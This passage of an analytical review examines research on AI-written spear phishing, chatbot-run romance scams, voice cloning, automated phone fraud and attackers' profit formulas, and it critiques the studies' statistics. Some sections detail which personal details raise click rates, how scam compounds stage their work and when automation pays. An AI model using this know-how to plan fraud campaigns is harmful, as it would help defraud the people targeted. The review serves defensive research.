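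The two results are compatible. A strong model may well match a person who writes to each target separately, but neither experiment compared the two directly. There is no strong reason to accept Czybik and colleagues' suggestion that their researcher's 24.2% sets an upper bound for more advanced models. That figure comes from one person spending seven minutes per target, and a model could read far more than five pages in that time.

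### When everyone gets the same email

AI and human writers seem to be about equally good at generic phishing. The two generic emails in the German experiment had overall click rates of 3.7% and 4.1%. The AI-written one did somewhat better among staff with public information, but the difference could be due to chance.

Other large experiments had similar results. Bethany and colleagues tested about 9,000 people at a university for *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024). In lateral phishing, the attacker writes from inside an organisation, usually from a colleague's hijacked account. According to Czybik and colleagues, the study showed that AI-written emails can match human-written ones.

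Weinz and colleagues ran a still larger test, with more than 36,000 employees at three organisations. According to Czybik and colleagues, click rates exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and the AI-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones. Click rates differ between workplaces for many reasons, including what the email offers and how much training staff have had, so a 30% rate at one company and a 10% rate at another are weak evidence that the first email was more convincing.

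These experiments test writing quality, since everyone in a group received the same text or a close variant. A competent attacker can write one good email by hand and send it to everybody. AI is more useful for generic phishing when the attacker writes badly or doesn't know the recipients' language, and experiments that compare AI with competent human writers don't measure that advantage.

### Asking people what they would do

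Sending deceptive emails about someone's real colleagues and projects could cause trouble at work, so some researchers show people the messages and ask for their reactions instead. This allows more detailed comparisons, but people who know they are judging phishing are more alert than people clearing their inbox. They may also act differently from how they say they would.

In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot study at Brigham Young University. Twenty-five people supplied details about their work, their hobbies and something they had posted on social media. Each then received 12 printed text messages based on those details, six written by GPT-4 and six by cybersecurity students. Participants ranked the messages from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would have clicked.

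On average, GPT-4's messages ranked 6.41 and the students' 6.58, which is practically the same. The estimated chance of a click was 28.0% for GPT-4's messages and 21.3% for the students'. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), meaning that a gap at least that large would occur fairly often even if the two kinds of message were equally convincing. Participants also couldn't tell them apart, identifying the author correctly 52% of the time when guessing would have given 50%.

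The subject of the message mattered more than whether GPT-4 or a person wrote it. People said they would click on 38% of the messages about their jobs, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about social media posts. The human writers were students doing an exercise, so the pilot doesn't show how GPT-4 would compare with an experienced fraudster.

In September 2026 KSL reported the pilot under a much stronger headline, *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*. The article gave the click rates of 28% and 21% without mentioning that the difference could be chance. It also said that AI matched or outperformed humans "in 80% of cases". That is probably a misreading of Francia and colleagues' estimate of an 80.3% probability that GPT-4 had any advantage at all, which is not a share of cases. The same calculation gave only a 20% probability that GPT-4 raised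 the odds of a click by more than half.

The article also said that people are 2.3 times more likely to click on a message that mentions a coworker. This figure seems to come from a newer survey by the same research group, *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), in which 180 working adults in the United States judged phishing emails that GPT-4o had written for them. Every email mentioned the recipient's workplace. Some added the person's name and job title, others also described their duties, and the most detailed ones also mentioned a coworker and a shared project.

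| Details available to the model | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Adding name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Adding duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Adding a coworker and a project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The share of people who said they would open the link rose by about a third from the least to the most detailed emails. The factor of 2.3 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of clicking (the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click), adjusted for differences between participants. An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio between the click rates, and news reports often confuse the two.

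The survey had no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI-written ones work better, but it does show why tailoring sometimes fails. Participants' comments on personal details were more often positive than negative, but a third were negative. Mistakes put people off. One participant received an email about lesson plans but didn't write any, and another got one supposedly from an events team that didn't exist. In the earlier pilot, someone noticed straight away that there was "no Mike at work".

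Such mistakes would be more common in a real attack. The survey's participants typed in their own job titles, coworkers and projects, whereas an attacker's software has to find these details and may invent any it can't find. The most convincing detail in the survey, a coworker named together with a shared project, is also harder to find online than a job title.

Detailed emails also led to fewer reports. Among people who said they wouldn't open the link, 37% would have reported the least detailed emails and 28% the most detailed ones. More of them would have deleted the detailed emails without reporting them, which protects the individual but leaves the employer unaware that someone is targeting its staff.

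Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues compared a selection of their AI-written, Instagram-based phishing emails with phishing from real criminals, testing them on strangers rather than the account owners. Each of the 70 participants judged three phishing emails, either all AI-written or all from criminals, and two ordinary emails. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the AI-written phishing 2.75 for suspiciousness and the criminals' phishing 4.44. They rated the ordinary emails shown alongside the AI-written ones 3.11, slightly more suspicious than the AI-written phishing.

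The comparison favours the AI in two ways. The real phishing emails came from a database of emails that people had reported as phishing, so it may have missed the most convincing ones. The participants were also reading messages meant for other people, so they could judge whether an email sounded personal but not whether its details were true. The same researchers had found that most of the names in their AI-written emails were fabricated. An intended recipient might notice that they have no friend called Sophie, but a participant could not.

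### How far the results apply to newer models

Both click experiments used models from 2024 to write the emails, and no click experiment with a 2026 model seems to have been published yet. Newer models are much better at research and long documents, which should mean fewer wrong names, thin profiles and lost details. They would probably do better than the small models in the German experiment, but it is hard to say by how much.

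Past experiments are only a rough guide to how AI-written phishing emails are improving. In an earlier experiment by Heiding and other colleagues, with 112 participants, GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44%, and the best human-written ones up to 79%. In the 2024 experiment, both reached 54%. The gap closed mainly because the human-written email did worse. The two experiments also used different emails and participants.

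Heiding and colleagues also graded the AI's writing in both years. They would have left 25% of the 2023 emails unchanged, compared with 71% of those from 2024. The improvement is plausible, but every percentage for 2023 is a multiple of 25, so the grades may come from as few as four emails. The researchers also knew which emails were newer and were grading their own system's output.

A decisive experiment would give a current model and a skilled person the same public information about several hundred people, have each write individual emails to half of them, and send a generic email to a comparable group. The German researchers' manual emails took nearly 12 hours for 100 people, so the person's share of the work would be laborious but feasible.

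## Keeping up a deception by chat, voice and video

A fake login page can capture a password within a minute of the click. Persuading a stranger to send their savings takes days or weeks, because the victim has to learn to trust someone they have never met, and this leaves plenty of time for them to change their mind. The fraudster must answer every message, remember what the victim said last week and explain away each doubt. Until recently only a person could do this, and much of that work was wasted on people who backed out before paying. Language models can now write the replies and synthetic voices can speak them. In experiments, people have trusted these systems and revealed secrets to them, but there is much less evidence that the systems can get people to send money.

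### Why an implausible opening saves work

In the "Nigerian" email scam, a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune and later asks for fees to release it. An invented example:

> I am the widow of a late oil minister. My husband left $38 million in a vault in Lagos, and I need an honest foreigner to receive it.

By 2012 most internet users treated the Nigerian scam story as a joke, yet 51% of the scam emails in one online collection still named Nigeria and a further 34% named another West African country. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), argued that the absurdity helps the scammer. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with someone who replies takes hours, which are wasted if that person believes the story for a fortnight and then asks a sensible relative. An outlandish email deters such people at the start, and the few who still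 reply are unusually likely to pay.

The argument can be put as a formula. Among the people who reply, let d be the share who will eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them and C the cost of corresponding with someone who doesn't pay. The average profit per reply is dG − (1 − d)C, so answering everyone is worthwhile only if

d > C / (G + C)

Suppose a victim brings in $2,000 and a failed correspondence costs $20 of somebody's time. Then about 1% of those who reply have to pay for the scammer to break even. The figures below are invented, but they show how an outlandish email can make more profit from fewer victims.

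| Opening | Replies | Victims | Profit if a failed conversation costs $20 | Profit if it costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 8 | −$3,840 | about $15,900 |
| Outlandish | 100 | 5 | $8,100 | about $9,990 |

Herley didn't measure how many people reply to each kind of email or how many of them pay. The emails fit the theory, but scammers who copied one another's letters would produce the same pattern.

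### When replies cost almost nothing

The last column of the table shows what happens if software writes the replies. At 10 cents per failed conversation, only one reply in 20,000 has to lead to a payment, and the plausible email earns more because it finds more victims. With these numbers, it earns more whenever a conversation costs less than about $6.70. When an attack is free, Herley writes, "there's little point in restraint." Cheap replies should therefore make opening messages more believable, and people will lose an obvious warning sign.

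They would also weaken the defence of wasting scammers' time. Herley suggested flooding scammers with false leads, since when few people would pay, a tenfold drop in their share can cut the number of victims a thousandfold. The phone company O2 has built Daisy, a talkative AI persona that keeps phone scammers on the line. Such tactics work well when a scammer has to sit through each call, but poorly when the scammer's software can hold thousands of calls at once.

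Collecting the money remains expensive, because criminals have to recruit and manage money mules, the accomplices who move it on. If every payment still takes human effort, a fraudster has to screen victims, but can do it much later. Software could chat with everybody who answers, and a person would take over only when someone seemed ready to pay. Some criminal organisations already divide the work this way, but with people instead of software doing the early chatting.

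### Who does the talking in romance-baiting

In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency investment site. Many of the scammers are trafficking victims held in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five people who had lost money and 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level workers and 30 held more senior or specialised roles.

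The scam can be divided into three stages. In the Hook, workers contact large numbers of strangers. In the Line, they build trust through daily messages. In the Sinker, senior staff take over, and the victim invests, sees fake profits and comes under pressure to invest more. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line. The other 13% managed the operation, took the money, laundered it and ran the technology. These percentages come from that division alone, but the insiders consistently described the same handover to senior staff.

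These gangs typically open with a friendly text to a "wrong number" rather than an absurd message, and screen people in the chat that follows. Workers have to find out the person's job, family situation, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team drops anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. Herley's formula can explain the difference. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the gangs pay little for coerced labour, so they can afford many more failed conversations than a lone email scammer can.

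From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history. Workers still copied the text into and out of ChatGPT themselves. Fewer than 35% described experiments with further automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once, and nobody reported software running the whole Line stage.

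The insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through its developer's API. Gressel and colleagues give no figures for either cost. They expect falling prices and police raids on compounds to push the gangs towards automation. This is plausible, but a gang that has already paid for buildings, guards and local protection may be slow to change.

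### A week of chatting with a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the Line stage. They recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed that both partners were people, but one was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks and kept the conversation platonic. Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 finished.

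The volunteers trusted the model more. It scored higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004), on a scale of felt connection (p = 0.020) and on the overall average (p = 0.007). It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online communication, but those differences could be due to chance. The volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the model, and one called it "a very good listener". It sometimes forgot a name or introduced itself twice, but the volunteers accepted its excuses.

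On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) installed the model's app and about four (18%) installed the human partner's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but with so few people it passes an exact statistical test only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, and some people will install one but not the other.

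The human partners were also a fairly weak standard of comparison, because they were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their jobs. An experienced scammer has months of practice and, in a scam compound, may face violence for missing a quota. The experiment shows that a model can keep up a friendship for a week with people who have agreed to keep talking, but not how many strangers would answer the first message, or how many would send their savings to a new friend who had persuaded them to try a free app.

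### Telling a cloned voice from a real one

Voice cloning software copies a voice from a recording, often a short one, and can then speak any text in that voice. A fraudster can use it to sound like a victim's daughter or manager. A cloned voice may sound human without sounding much like the person it copies, so researchers test both whether listeners notice that it is artificial and whether they think it is that person's voice.

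*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested 604 listeners on clones of 220 speakers. About half the listeners judged identity, and the other half judged whether a voice was real. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 50 people each. The largest test of identity, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), collected judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures.

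| Judgment | Study | Cloned voice | Real voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker as in another, real recording | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | 83% | 100% |
| Same speaker as in another, real recording | Tang and Groh | 59% | 69% |
| Voice is human | Barrington and colleagues | 39% | 67% |
| Voice is human | Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 58% | 62% |
| Voice is human | Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 70% | 72% |

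The results of the two identity tests differ less than they appear to, because the tests used different kinds of recordings. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips for one project on the same web application, so two genuine clips of one person sounded alike. Tang and Groh took their clips from different interviews and podcasts, and listeners often failed to match even two real recordings of one person. In that test, listeners accepted clones as the same person ten percentage points less often than real recordings, but much more often than recordings of a different speaker, which they accepted 26% of the time.

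In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners could barely tell voice clones from real voices, although the researchers had cleaned up all the recordings first. Generic AI voices, which don't copy a particular person, were easier to spot, and listeners took them for human only about 40% of the time.

In a fraud, the listener often knows the voice well. Tang and Groh cite earlier research in which people were better at recognising familiar voices, and in 78% of their own trials the listener didn't name the speaker correctly. Parents might therefore do better than these figures suggest, or they might do worse because a frightening call over a bad line gives them little chance to listen carefully. None of these experiments tested calls like that.

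*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 people could tell AI voices from human ones in clips scripted from bank, tax and prize scams. They labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They relied on signs such as pauses and filler words, which the researchers had written into the scripts for both kinds of voice. But there were only 16 clips, from two AI voices and two human speakers, so the low score may have a lot to do with those four voices.

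Training doesn't seem to make people much better at recognising AI voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes the gains as modest, and in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but didn't improve how well they identified them.

### Calls with nobody on the other end

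*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a system for vishing, or phishing by phone. It connects a language model, which generates the words, to speech software and a phone line. The researchers who built ViKing hired 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company, and gave them fictitious secrets including a password and the chief executive's direct number. Each participant took three calls, one of which was an attempt to get a secret.

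ViKing obtained the secret from 124 of the 240 people, or 52%. It succeeded with 46 of the 60 who received no warning, and with 20 of the 60 whose instructions mentioned that phone fraudsters had already attacked the company. The services behind the calls cost about $420, or roughly 60 cents per call.

Role play probably inflated these rates, since the secrets weren't real and the participants' job was to help callers. ViKing also had obvious flaws. It interrupted people, paused for around two seconds before answering and once introduced itself to a participant using that person's own name. When the researchers revealed that the caller was an AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Even if everyone who hadn't noticed gave up the secret, at least 81 people must have revealed it to a caller they later said they had recognised as a machine.

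Some of that recognition may be hindsight. In the WhatsApp experiment, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked out the AI partner once they knew there was one, although few had seriously doubted that partner before. Recognising an automated caller is also not much protection if the request sounds normal, because many legitimate companies now use them.

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) showed that voice agents could also carry out the practical steps of common phone scams and try again when the victim gave them wrong information. It did not cover persuasion.

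The best evidence on persuading people to pay comes from legal debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people in China who had fallen behind on consumer loans, partly through a randomised experiment. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Switching to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers first called by an AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. Newer voice systems may do better, and a borrower avoiding a debt may not respond like someone who thinks a relative is in trouble. Still, these were real people deciding about their own money, and the result is a good reason not to treat ViKing's 52% as a forecast of losses.

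### An alleged $129 million impersonation

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a fraud that allegedly took about $129 million. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes it as a voice and video scheme. The indictment alleges that the group targeted thousands of companies, using AI to imitate chief executives and posing as real lawyers, according to *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026).

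In October 2024 an employee of a New York investment bank received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive. It mentioned a confidential deal and came with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer. The fake lawyer had a handwritten script. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed, the lawyer was to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody had yet. The group wanted about $2.85 million. The employee authorised a transfer, but Brinsa reports that the bank's back office stopped it.

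No court has yet tested the allegation that AI was used, and the men are presumed innocent. Even on the prosecutors' account, the approach to the bank also relied on an ordinary email, a stolen professional identity and a script that discouraged the employee from asking colleagues.

Far more is known about the AI used in a political case from January 2024. Tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a political consultant was behind the call and that a magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, a service that offers voice cloning from $5 a month. The call was a recording, however, so no one had to answer questions in Biden's voice.

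### Video calls, second checks and the money

People who suspect an online friend often ask for a video call, which used to be a serious obstacle for scammers and is now a smaller one. At least three quarters of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI described synthetic media as routine, including short "verification" calls in which software replaced the worker's face. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a ring in Hong Kong that used AI-generated faces on video calls and took more than $46 million, according to police. Face-swapped calls still take up a worker's time, because somebody has to sit in front of the camera and talk, so the compounds keep them brief and rare.

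A check through a second channel is harder to get past because it doesn't depend on spotting the fake. Of the 116 participants who didn't give ViKing the secret, 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to pass the call to a colleague or asking for the request by email. ViKing then hung up. At the investment bank, the back office intervened after the employee had already been fooled.

The gangs don't trust software with the Sinker, the last stage, when they take the victim's money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that only the most skilled staff handle it, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. Those staff have to read the victim's mood and overcome last-minute resistance, while the organisation runs the fake investment site and moves the proceeds through a chain of transactions. The staff are much harder to replace than the site, a copy of which costs a little over $200,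 according to one trafficking survivor.

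## What cheaper tailoring does to an attacker's profit

AI makes tailored phishing more profitable mainly by saving time. Heiding and colleagues estimate that someone who sends AI-tailored emails makes about $66 an hour more than an average American wage, while an expert who writes each email by hand makes $31 less than that wage. Both figures depend on guesses about how often a click turns into money, and both leave out the work of collecting it. With the click rates from the German university, AI tailoring is more profitable than generic phishing once a click is worth more than about 66 cents.

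### Profit per hour

When *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared an attacker's costs and benefits, automated research on the targets was still a plan for a future study. Heiding and colleagues have since built such a system and put numbers on it, using this formula:

Profit per hour = (m × p × q − C) / t − w

Here m is the payoff from one successful attack, p is the click rate, and q is the conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in a gain for the attacker. C is the fixed cost of an email, t is the hours of human time it takes, and w is the hourly wage the attacker could earn in an ordinary job instead. The paper prints the cost of an attack as wt − C, but C is an expense, and the published results add it to wt.

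The researchers set m at $136 and used 2.35% as their middle value for q, so an average click is worth $3.20. An AI-tailored email gets a click 53.8% of the time, so it earns $1.72 on average. It costs five cents to send, four for the language models and one for replacing domains that spam filters have begun to block. That leaves a profit of $1.67 per email. An attacker who spends one minute on each email makes about $100 an hour, or $66 after subtracting the average US hourly wage of $34.55.

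The expert's email has a click rate of 54.2% and earns $1.72 per email after costs, five cents more than the AI's. But each one takes 30 minutes to write, so the expert sends only two an hour and makes $3.44, $31 less than the hourly wage.

Heiding and colleagues repeated the calculation for a low and a high conversion rate, and for a global average wage of $2.25 an hour.

| Wage given up | Conversion rate | Generic email | Human expert | AI |
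|---|---|---|---|---|
| $34.55 | 0.6% | −$34.2 | −$33.7 | −$11.2 |
| $34.55 | 2.35% | −$33.1 | −$31.1 | $65.7 |
| $34.55 | 7.9% | −$29.6 | −$22.9 | $309.6 |
| $2.25 | 0.6% | −$1.9 | −$1.4 | $21.1 |
| $2.25 | 2.35% | −$0.8 | $1.2 | $98.0 |
| $2.25 | 7.9% | $2.7 | $9.4 | $341.9 |

### Where the minutes come from

These results depend on the time figures, and some of them are odd. In the table, every generic email takes 15 minutes, although a spammer can send the same text to a million people without spending extra time. Generic phishing looks so unprofitable here only because of that 15-minute figure.

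The figure of 30 minutes per person for the expert has a similar problem, because all 24 people in that group got the same text. If the text took half an hour to write, the experts spent 75 seconds per recipient, and at the middle conversion rate they would have made $48 an hour above the US wage. So the table combines the click rate of a mass mailing with the labour cost of individually written messages. Even with a more varied audience, an attacker could write a new text for each department and still spend far less than 30 minutes per person.

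The one minute per AI-written email is also an assumption, since the fully automated system needs no human time per email. If the attacker spent six seconds on each, hourly revenue would be ten times higher. If the attacker spent no time, the formula would stop working because it divides by t. The supply of people worth writing to limits such an attacker, so profit per recipient is a more useful measure than profit per hour.

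The researchers also calculated the profit when people checked the AI's emails, which took an average of 4 minutes 24 seconds per email. They report a profit of $7.4 an hour at the US wage and the middle conversion rate, but using the average time in their formula gives a loss of about $11 an hour. The published figure is probably an average of each email's hourly profit, which gives most weight to the emails that took the least time. On either figure, the checking was a waste of money because it raised the click rate by only two percentage points.

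### Paying for the software

Somebody has to build the system first. Heiding and colleagues put this at 260 hours of work at $62 an hour, or $16,120. With the $2.25 wage, each AI email makes a profit of $5.69, $1.63 or 35 cents, depending on the conversion rate. Dividing the development cost by these profits gives the number of people the attacker must write to before breaking even:

- 2,832 at the high conversion rate
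- 9,878 at the middle rate
- 45,860 at the low rate

Attacking the German university, which has 7,741 employees, would recover the investment only at the high rate. An attacker who gives up a US wage would need about 3,100 recipients to break even at the high rate and 14,700 at the middle rate, and would lose money on every email at the low rate.

Heiding and colleagues also say that AI is more profitable than human experts for groups of around 5,000, whatever the conversion rate. This doesn't follow from their current figures. At the $2.25 wage, AI saves a little over $1 per recipient compared with the expert, so recovering $16,120 takes more than 15,000 recipients. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), used a Russian wage of $5.47, which puts the break-even point at about 6,200 recipients,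 closer to the claimed 5,000.

The development cost is a rough guess based on one team's experience. An attacker who reuses open-source tools would pay less, and one who buys or copies a finished system might pay very little. The break-even sizes shrink in proportion to the development cost.

### When tailoring beats generic phishing

An attacker who already sends generic emails needs to know whether tailoring adds more than it costs. It does if

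value of a click > extra cost per email / gain in click rate

The value of a click is m × q, the average amount an attacker eventually makes from it. The other numbers come from Czybik and colleagues, who spent about $20 on web searches and estimated $100 for renting a graphics processor for 50 hours, or three cents for each of 4,010 emails. Their researcher took seven minutes to tailor each email by hand, which costs $4.03 at the US wage and 26 cents at the global one. Among staff with public information available about them, the click rates were 5.9% for generic emails, 10.4% for AI-tailored ones and 24.2% for those tailored by hand.

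The following calculation, which neither research group made, combines the German click rates and costs with Heiding and colleagues' two wages. It sets the extra cost of a generic email at zero.

| Choice | Extra cost per email | Extra clicks per 100 emails | A click must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tailoring instead of generic | $0.03 | 4.5 | $0.66 |
| By hand instead of generic, at $2.25 an hour | $0.26 | 18.4 | $1.43 |
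| By hand instead of generic, at $34.55 an hour | $4.03 | 18.4 | $22 |
| By hand instead of AI, at $2.25 an hour | $0.23 | 13.9 | $1.68 |
| By hand instead of AI, at $34.55 an hour | $4.00 | 13.9 | $29 |

The thresholds are rough because the click rates come from small groups. Given sampling error alone, the first could be anywhere from about 45 cents to $1.30, and the last from about $17 to $60.

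Heiding and colleagues consider three scenarios, in which a click is worth 82 cents, $3.20 or $10.74. AI-tailored email is clearly more profitable than generic email at the two higher values, but at 82 cents the difference is too small to matter. Paying someone an American wage to write the emails by hand loses money in all three scenarios.

At $2.25 an hour, though, writing by hand is more profitable than using AI in the upper two scenarios. When a click is worth $3.20, the attacker makes about 51 cents per recipient by hand, 30 cents with AI and 19 cents with generic email. Insiders at scam compounds likewise told Gressel and colleagues that coerced workers were still cheaper than software. But the person whose emails got the 24.2% click rate was a senior researcher with phishing expertise, and people with that skill seldom work for $2.25 an hour. Writing to all 4,010 people by hand would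 also take 468 hours.

The comparison depends even more on the quality of the AI. Czybik and colleagues used small models. A model that matched their researcher's click rate for a few cents would be the better choice at either wage. Spending much more on research is harder to justify. Chen and colleagues' agent could build a detailed profile for a little under $3. Even if such a profile raised the click rate to 24.2%, a click would have to be worth about $16 to cover the cost.

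At $3.20 per click, AI tailoring earns an attacker about 11.5 cents more per recipient than a generic email would. An attacker who had to spend $16,120 on the software would therefore need around 140,000 recipients with public information to recover it, compared with the 9,878 in the paper. This suggests that the first attackers to profit from tailoring will be those who get the software cheaply or whose victims are worth more than average.

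### How much is a click worth?

The least certain number in the formula is q, the share of clicks on a phishing link that make money. Researchers have no good data on it, so Heiding and colleagues borrowed conversion rates from legitimate marketing. Their low figure of 0.6% comes from real estate, their high figure of 7.9% comes from food and drink, and 2.35% is the median across industries. They acknowledge that the rate for phishing could be higher, because someone who believed the email may also believe the next page, or lower, because some people realise their mistake before typing anything. The rate could also differ between kinds of email. Someone who clicks on a tailored invitation may be more or less willing to enter a password than someone who clicks on a password warning, and neither click experiment measured this.

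The $136 payoff comes from an industry web page and is probably based on FBI figures for 2021. Trusted Reviews' *These are the FBI's top online crimes* lists 323,972 reports of phishing and related scams that year and losses of $44,213,707, or $136 per report.

If so, the formula uses the wrong average. It needs the payoff from a successful attack, because q already accounts for the failures, but many people who report a crime to the FBI have lost nothing. In 2024, only about 256,000 of nearly 860,000 complaints of all kinds involved a loss, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025). If the same share of the 2021 phishing reports had involved a loss, the average payoff would be about $460, and every click would be worth more than three times as much.

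The largest losses may not count as phishing. Business email compromise, in which someone poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money, is second on the FBI's list of the ten costliest types of crime in 2025, and phishing isn't on the list. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) gives 24,768 complaints of business email compromise and more than $3 billion in losses, or over $120,000 per complaint. If one click in a thousand led to a loss of that size, each click would be worth $120, and an expert on an American wage could profitably write to every target by hand. Cheap AI tailoring makes the most difference for people whose clicks are worth a few dollars, since attackers could already profit from writing by hand to a company's finance department.

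An attacker also gains less than the victim loses, because banks recover some of the money and accomplices take a share. Heiding and colleagues assume that people who are easy to fool have as much to lose as anyone else, and the formula leaves out the risk of prison. They cite Konradt and colleagues, who concluded that phishing paid so badly that only people with a strong appetite for risk would take it up.

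### The work after the click

Heiding and colleagues leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and say this probably makes their profit estimates too high. Herley argues that an attacker's costs must include it. Someone with a stolen bank password has to keep finding new money mules, because each can handle only one or two transfers before the bank starts reversing them. Herley cites anecdotal reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

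Under the formula, this omission affects the AI attacker's profit far more than the expert's. At the middle conversion rate, the AI attacker gets one payout for every 79 emails, which take about 80 minutes. If collecting each payout takes another hour, profit at the US wage falls from $66 an hour to $22, and if it takes two and a half hours, the profit disappears. The expert already spends 39 hours on emails for each payout, so an extra hour hardly changes the result. If collecting took ten hours, the AI attacker would make about $12 an hour before wages and the expert just under $3. That is about four times as much, compared with 29 times when collecting takes no time.

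Software might take over some of this work too. In Squire (2026), *I Do Intend to Deliver*, ten language models played both the buyers and a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The buyer agreed to pay in 737 of 1,200 conversations, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per agreed payment. At that price, conversation would be a negligible part of the cost of a $70 fraud.

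But the buyers were programs instructed to act interested in the furniture and to accept a delivery fee. Most needed little persuading, but those instructed not to send money to strangers paid in only 21% of the conversations where the seller went along with the scam. Squire also left out creating marketplace accounts and receiving real payments, so the experiment did not test the part of the work that Herley considered the bottleneck.

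### When recipients and filters adapt

The formula treats the click rate as fixed, but people who receive many tailored emails will probably learn to distrust them. Heiding and colleagues say the large profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

The German experiment gives some idea of a warning's effect, since its participants had just received one. If the click rate falls from 53.8% to the experiment's 10.4% and nothing else changes, the profit of $66 an hour at the US wage becomes a loss of about $18. At the global wage, AI phishing still makes about $15 an hour, but the attacker needs nearly 66,000 recipients to recover the development cost. Part of the drop in click rate reflects the experiment's weaker models and different participants, not only the warning.

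Better filters would work in much the same way. If they stopped nine out of ten AI emails, each email sent would earn 17 cents on average. That is still more than the nine cents an email costs an attacker on the global wage, but much less than the 63 cents it costs one who gives up a US wage. Filtering therefore discourages attackers most when they could earn good wages in other work. It does less against a fully automated system, which has almost no labour cost to recover.

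Attackers will respond in turn. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) describes spear phishing as a game in which the sender moves first and tries to predict how the recipient will reason about the message. The sender usually doesn't know how the recipient thinks, so they guess and adjust after seeing what happens. The click rate therefore depends on both sides' strategies and changes when either side learns. Zhu's framework doesn't predict where the rate would settle, and finding out would require repeated experiments on the same people.

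Cheaper messages can also work against the attacker, who has less reason to end a conversation even when the other party is a decoy. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes a simulation in which decoys keep scammers talking to extract information about them. When each message cost the scammer an eighth as much, the rate at which the decoys obtained information rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, and scammers no longer gave up on conversations.

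### What "up to 50 times" means

Heiding and colleagues claim in their abstract that AI makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable, but that ratio doesn't appear in their table of hourly profits. At the global wage, AI makes 36 times as much as the expert at the high conversion rate and 82 times as much at the middle one. In the other four cases the expert loses money, so there is no meaningful ratio. The 50 may be left over from the 2024 version, where the expert made a profit in only one case, earning $6.1 an hour against $338.6 for AI, a ratio of about 55.

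Ratios like these are unstable because the expert's profit is close to zero. If the wage in the middle case were $3.40 instead of $2.25, using AI would be more than 2,000 times as profitable as using an expert, even though the profit from AI would be slightly lower. Before subtracting wages, an attacker using AI makes about 29 times as much per hour as an expert, almost entirely because the attacker sends 60 emails in the time an expert sends two.

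The advantage per recipient is much smaller. At the global wage and the middle conversion rate, the attacker makes $1.63 from each AI email and about 60 cents from each of the expert's, a ratio of 2.7. At the high conversion rate the ratio is only 1.2.

With a list of 1,000 people, either method would get about 540 clicks and bring in roughly $1,700, but the expert would need 500 hours and the attacker with AI about 17. So none of the ratios above means that an attacker with AI gets 50 times as many victims or 50 times as much money. Victims' total losses would rise only if the attacker used the 483 hours saved to write to more people.

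## What is observed in real fraud

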